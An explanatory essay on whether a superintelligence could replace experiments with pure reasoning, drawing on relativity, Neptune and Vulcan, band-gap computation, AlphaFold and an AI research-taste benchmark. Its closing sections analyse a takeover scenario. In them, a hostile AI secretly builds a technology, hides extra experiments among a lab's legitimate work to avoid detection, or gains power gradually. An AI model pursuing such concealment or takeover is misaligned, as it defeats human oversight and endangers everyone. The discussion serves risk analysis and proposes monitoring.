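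Many quick, unreliable tests can also replace a slow, reliable one. If each test is right 70 percent of the time and the tests' errors are independent, the majority result of 25 tests is right about 98 percent of the time. But if all 25 use animal cells that react differently from human ones, they will tend to be wrong together, and more data of the same kind will not help.

Sometimes a designer can skip the test by building something that works whatever the result would have been. The first caesium clock in orbit, launched in 1977 for what became GPS, carried a correction for general relativity that engineers could switch on from the ground. They let the clock run without it for about 20 days and found that it gained 38 microseconds a day, within 1 percent of the prediction. Then they switched the correction on.

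Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. But the project still took 13 years, and the better methods came from laboratory work as well as reasoning.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Collecting them takes time because researchers have to wait for cells to age. He writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

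Kelly agrees that AI will speed up science, but he argues against the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within days. In a shorter essay, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that imagination and persistence often matter more than IQ. That is a weaker argument against a superintelligence, which would have more imagination than people as well as a higher IQ.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a particular task, as an economist asks how much another pilot helps an air force that is short of planes. He lists five things that could limit the benefit:

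| Limit | Amodei's example |
|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Experiments on animals take months, and many must follow one another |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems stay unpredictable |
| Constraints from people | Clinical trials have legal requirements |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

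Amodei expects intelligence to work around many of these limits in time, for example by designing a bigger accelerator or finding ways to study in a dish what now requires live animals. He also gives CRISPR as an example of an answer hidden in old data. Biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for people to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

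Some readers think Amodei is too confident about the limits of inference, because nobody knows what a superintelligence could discover from existing data. The history of physics includes a few cases where we can check how much people could have inferred from the data they had.

### What Einstein had to go on

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is general relativity. They write that the theory waited eight years for a test on new data, but that careful thinkers could already tell it was right. (Eight years is correct only if the count starts in 1911, when Einstein predicted that the Sun would bend starlight, by half the true amount. He completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before astronomers photographed the bending at the eclipse of May 1919.)

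Einstein had few new measurements to work from when he developed general relativity, but he had a lot of older evidence. The physicist Loránd Eötvös had shown, to better than one part in ten million, that gravity accelerates different materials equally. Decades of experiments on electricity and light supported special relativity. Newton's theory matched nearly everything astronomers saw, so any replacement had to agree with it almost exactly for slow objects in weak gravity. Shalyt and colleagues stress that Einstein built his theory from principles, not from data about Mercury, and looked for confirmation afterwards.

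Mercury then provided it. The planet's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns. The pull of the other planets explains about 530 arcseconds of turning per century, where an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, but astronomers measured about 43 more. At 43 arcseconds a century, the ellipse would need three million years to turn all the way round. General relativity predicts an extra turn in each orbit of

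$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1-e^2)}$$

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the ellipse and e measures how elongated it is. For Mercury this gives 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. Einstein could not have adjusted anything in the formula to fit, because other measurements had already fixed every quantity in it.

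*Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes an earlier attempt at the same calculation, in notes from June 1913 in which Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested a draft of the theory. They first got about 1,800 arcseconds, which Einstein marked "independently checked". But they had made the Sun's mass ten times too large, and the formula squares the mass, so the draft actually predicted 18. Astronomers then put the unexplained shift at 45, give or take 5. Einstein kept quiet about the result and went on working on the draft for two more years. Janssen and Renn call this perfectly rational, since something else might have explained the rest of the shift.

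The episode supports Yudkowsky and Soares in a way they don't mention. Einstein's notebook from 1912 and 1913 shows that he considered equations close to the final ones and dropped them for mistaken reasons. He was not waiting for data, so a better mathematician with the same evidence might have finished more than two years earlier than he did.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that scientists gave the Mercury result too little credit because the data were older than the theory. Weinstein (2022) discusses the same problem in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*. Bayes' rule does not depend on when a measurement was made, so in principle a theory that predicts 43 arcseconds without any adjustment deserves as much credit for an old measurement as for a new one. But old data are easier to fit by luck. Suppose a mind invents a million theories, and one in ten happens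 to give a shift between 40 and 50 arcseconds. Then 100,000 of them fit Mercury, and the mind needs other evidence to choose between them. The faster a mind invents theories, the sooner its old data will be insufficient to choose between them.

Even the best principles of the time allowed more than one theory. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory that also reconciled gravity with special relativity. It implied that Mercury's orbit turns backwards by about 7 arcseconds a century and that the Sun does not bend light. The old data on Mercury were strong evidence against it, and the eclipse photographs ruled it out.

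### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's law predicted. The measurements might have been wrong, gravity might have worked differently so far from the Sun, or an unknown planet might have been pulling on Uranus. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed there was a planet and calculated where it should be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that place, after searching for less than an hour.

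Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune is probably the most famous success of reasoning ahead of observation, but Galle still had to find the planet with a telescope. John Couch Adams had attempted the same calculation in England, and his last prediction was about 12 degrees off. James Challis, searching from Cambridge, recorded Neptune twice in August 1846 without recognising it.

Neptune was also in much older records. Galileo drew it in 1612 and 1613, and observers in Paris catalogued it in May 1795, but they all mistook it for a star. A mind that had read every star catalogue might have noticed that a "star" in one was missing from the next, and so confirmed the planet without using a telescope.

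Le Verrier then explained Mercury's extra shift in the same way, proposing in 1859 that an unseen planet, or a belt of asteroids, lay closer to the Sun. A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault wrote to say that he had watched a black dot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier questioned him in person, announced the planet Vulcan in January 1860, and calculated that it circled the Sun every 19 days and 17 hours. As more sightings came in, he kept adjusting the orbit to fit them. Vulcan did not exist, but astronomers looked for it at eclipses until 1908, when the Lick Observatory in California declared the search over.

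Old records were more misleading for Vulcan, because they contained several mistaken reports of dots crossing the Sun. They also contained good reasons for doubt. Heinrich Schwabe had looked for such a planet on every clear day from 1826 to 1843 without finding one, and an astronomer in Brazil, who was studying the Sun through a better telescope at the time of Lescarbault's sighting, had seen nothing. A superintelligence would presumably have trusted Lescarbault less than Le Verrier did. But it could not easily have ruled out a belt of small asteroids as the cause of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and there was at least one other simple explanation. In 1894 Asaph Hall, an American astronomer, showed that the orbit would turn by the observed amount if gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2.

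*Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (2014) recounts a century of argument among philosophers over the two planets. Karl Popper described the proposal of Neptune as an attempt to shelter Newton's theory from refutation. Le Verrier did the same when he proposed a planet to explain Mercury's orbit, encouraged by having been right about Neptune. He needed observations to find out which of the two planets existed.

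### Known laws and unknown answers

Einstein and Le Verrier were looking for unknown laws and objects, but physicists already have the laws for everyday matter. One commenter in an online discussion of Amodei's views pointed out that these laws fit on a postcard, and asked what it means, in principle, to need an experiment. Another replied that the laws describe how things change but not what there is to begin with. Dogs obey the laws of physics, but so would countless animals that never evolved, so nobody could tell from the equations alone that dogs exist.

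Calculation is also a problem, even for simple materials. The physicist titotal, who works on such calculations, gives the example of the *band gap*, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. The gap determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell absorbs. In an idealised LED, a gap of 2.3 electronvolts gives green light, but a calculation 20 percent too low would predict red.

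In principle, the gap follows from a single equation, Schrödinger's:

$$\hat{H}\Psi = E\Psi$$

Here Ψ, the wavefunction, describes all the electrons together, E is their energy, and Ĥ encodes their motion and the forces on them. Because every electron repels every other, a computer can't treat them one at a time. If it divides each direction of space into K points, it needs a number for every possible arrangement of N electrons, which makes

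$$K^{3N}$$

numbers. One unit of table salt, a sodium and a chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. With only ten points in each direction, that takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the atoms in the observable universe. (titotal's other example is titanium dioxide, for which he counts 1,000 electrons in the smallest repeating unit. The common form has 76, so the total is 10²²⁸ instead of his 10³⁰⁰⁰, which is no more practical.)

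Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory or DFT, replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point in space, so ten points in each direction need only 1,000 numbers. But nobody knows the exact form of one term, which accounts for how the electrons affect each other, so physicists have to approximate it. A more accurate method called GW treats these effects better and costs more. *Beyond DFT electronic band structures via dual-space orbital learning* (2026) gives the usual growth in cost as N³ for DFT and about N⁴ for GW. titotal turns these rates into times, assuming that a supercomputer needs one minute for a DFT calculation with 100 electrons and ignoring other differences between the methods:

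| Electrons | DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Longer calculations reduce the error but do not eliminate it. In a 2006 comparison that titotal cites, the simplest kind of DFT often got the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. A full version of GW was still off by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide. He concludes that no current technique can guarantee an error below 1 percent for an arbitrary material. Physicists know the size of these errors only because somebody measured the real gaps.

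Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, thinks the only way to learn what some systems will do is to follow every step. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he calls this *computational irreducibility*. If he is right, an experiment can be the most efficient way to get an answer, because a grain of salt settles into its lowest-energy state without anyone solving an equation. But Wolfram also expects every such system to have some aspects that a shortcut can predict, and nobody has ruled out that band gaps are among them. The figure of 10⁸⁴ is what the crudest method requires, not a proven minimum.

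#### What machine learning has added

titotal would not rule out that machine learning could improve the accuracy of these calculations, but most of the professors he had spoken to were dismissive. Several recent results favour the optimists. Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, apply one learned correction to cheap DFT calculations and get gaps close to the measured ones, with an accuracy near that of GW. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning the GW Self-Energy Operator for Real Materials*, trained a model to imitate GW itself. On 174 test materials, its energies typically differed from those of a real GW calculation by 0.019 electronvolts. However, a perfect imitation would still have all of GW's own errors.

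Another approach is to learn the unknown term in DFT from data. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025) introduced Skala, a learned version of this term that is more accurate than leading conventional ones for a broad range of molecules and improves as its developers add high-accuracy data. Those data come from calculations that require a lot of computing power, so here computation takes the place of measurement. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) tests whether the accuracy carries over from molecules to solids by comparing calculated band gaps with experimental ones.

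No calculation can supply facts about a particular sample. If someone hands titotal a block of silicon, he can't state its exact properties without knowing its temperature, pressure and impurities. One phosphorus atom for every ten million silicon atoms hardly changes the band gap, but it gives the block about 500,000 times as many freely moving electrons as pure silicon has at room temperature. A superintelligence would have to measure the block or find a record of how it was made.

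### What AlphaFold learned from

The best reply to titotal came from a reader who mentioned AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The exact equations for a folding protein are also infeasible to solve, and earlier approximations were also poor. AlphaFold outperformed them all by learning from examples. Kelly's essay quotes a scenario he considers absurd, in which an AI might solve protein folding for artificial proteins within hours.

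AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over five decades. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for each measured one. The old data contained far more than people had extracted, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but AlphaFold could not have learned the patterns without the measurements. People trusted its predictions because it did well in a contest that compared them with newly measured structures the organisers had held back.

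titotal answered that success with one problem says little about another. He put AlphaFold's accuracy at around 90 percent, not 99.9, and suggested that folding was easier to improve on because people had been using rough rules for it, whereas the equation for electrons is exact. Other commenters noted that AlphaFold compares related proteins from different species, so it may do worse on artificial ones, and that evolution favours proteins that fold reliably, which may be the easier cases. These are fair reasons not to expect the same leap everywhere. They don't show that physicists are close to the best possible approximation for band gaps, and the results since then suggest that they weren't.

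### How much does a better choice of experiments save?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments. It used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test decides what to try and interprets the results. A separate AI agent, the same in every run, writes the code and carries out each experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip or 120 hours in total.

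Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two experts per task. They used the best human attempt as the standard. If a model matches that attempt's score with half the computing time, its *compute multiplier* is 2.

The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so on average it would need about 17 hours of experiments to match what the expert achieved in 40. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only eight tasks, and its 95 percent confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37. An average run with the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of speed, have doubled only every 14.6 months.

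One part of Jaffe and Sherburn's study comes close to measuring how far reasoning can replace experiments. They made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model then predicted results more often and searched the literature more widely. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes the possibility of no improvement.

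Models were also asked to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the descriptions and earlier results. The same experiment gives slightly different scores each time, so some error is unavoidable. That error is about a third as large as the error from guessing that each score will equal the previous one. The best models have closed about half the gap between the two.

Scoring in TasteVal usually takes under ten minutes and is very reliable, whereas a biologist may wait months for an ambiguous result. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The researchers found no component that was new to the literature in 540 final submissions by the models, or in the human experts' submissions.

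In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) found weaker evidence of good judgement by the models. Six leading models proposed 415 small experiments based on seven papers about language processing, and ranked them. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the most valuable one more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the first experiment each model wrote down.

### Would a hostile AI need experiments?

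titotal's reason for discussing band gaps was a scenario that Yudkowsky had offered as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. In it, an AI secretly designs a new technology, gets people to build it without knowing what it is, and uses it against everyone at once. titotal guesses that there is a better than 99 percent chance that at least one step would be impossible to work out without experiments.

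If so, he expects the AI to lose time, because it would have to set up laboratories and wait for results. It would also make mistakes, because it would be relying on approximate models, and some of them could be impossible to undo. Each experiment would also risk discovery. Suppose that risk is 2 percent per experiment, independent of the others. A plan that needs ten experiments would have an 82 percent chance of staying secret, and one that needs 100 would have only a 13 percent chance. An AI that chose its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently would need about 43 instead of 100, which would raise its chance to about 42 percent.

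That arithmetic supports titotal's proposal that people watch for suspicious experiments, perhaps with help from other AI systems. It also shows how much his argument depends on the number of experiments and the risk of each. An AI that already runs a laboratory for its owners could hide a few extra tests among thousands of legitimate ones, at far less than a 2 percent risk.

As with the password, critics mostly objected that he had ruled out only one plan. Some ways of doing enormous harm use existing technology and need no scientific breakthrough. Complexity theory can't rule out an AI as capable as the best human experts, because those experts exist. Many such systems working together might be dangerous enough. One commenter expected people to put AI in charge of weapons and factories anyway, so it would have much less to work out. Another compared a superintelligence to the chess champion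 Magnus Carlsen, who doesn't play perfectly but would still beat nearly anyone.

titotal accepts part of this. He writes that his analysis does not make world domination impossible, that a real AI would probably choose a different plan, and that people should examine the better plans in the same way. His argument is strong against a sudden attack with an invention that nobody has ever tested. It has little force against an AI that gains power slowly with tools people have given it, because that AI could learn from its mistakes as everyone else does.

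The need for experiments may hold back AI research least, because its experiments are computer programs and some finish within hours. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that progress on their eight small tasks carries over to research at the largest companies. Experiments at that scale would still need a great many chips, and their owners can record what runs on them.
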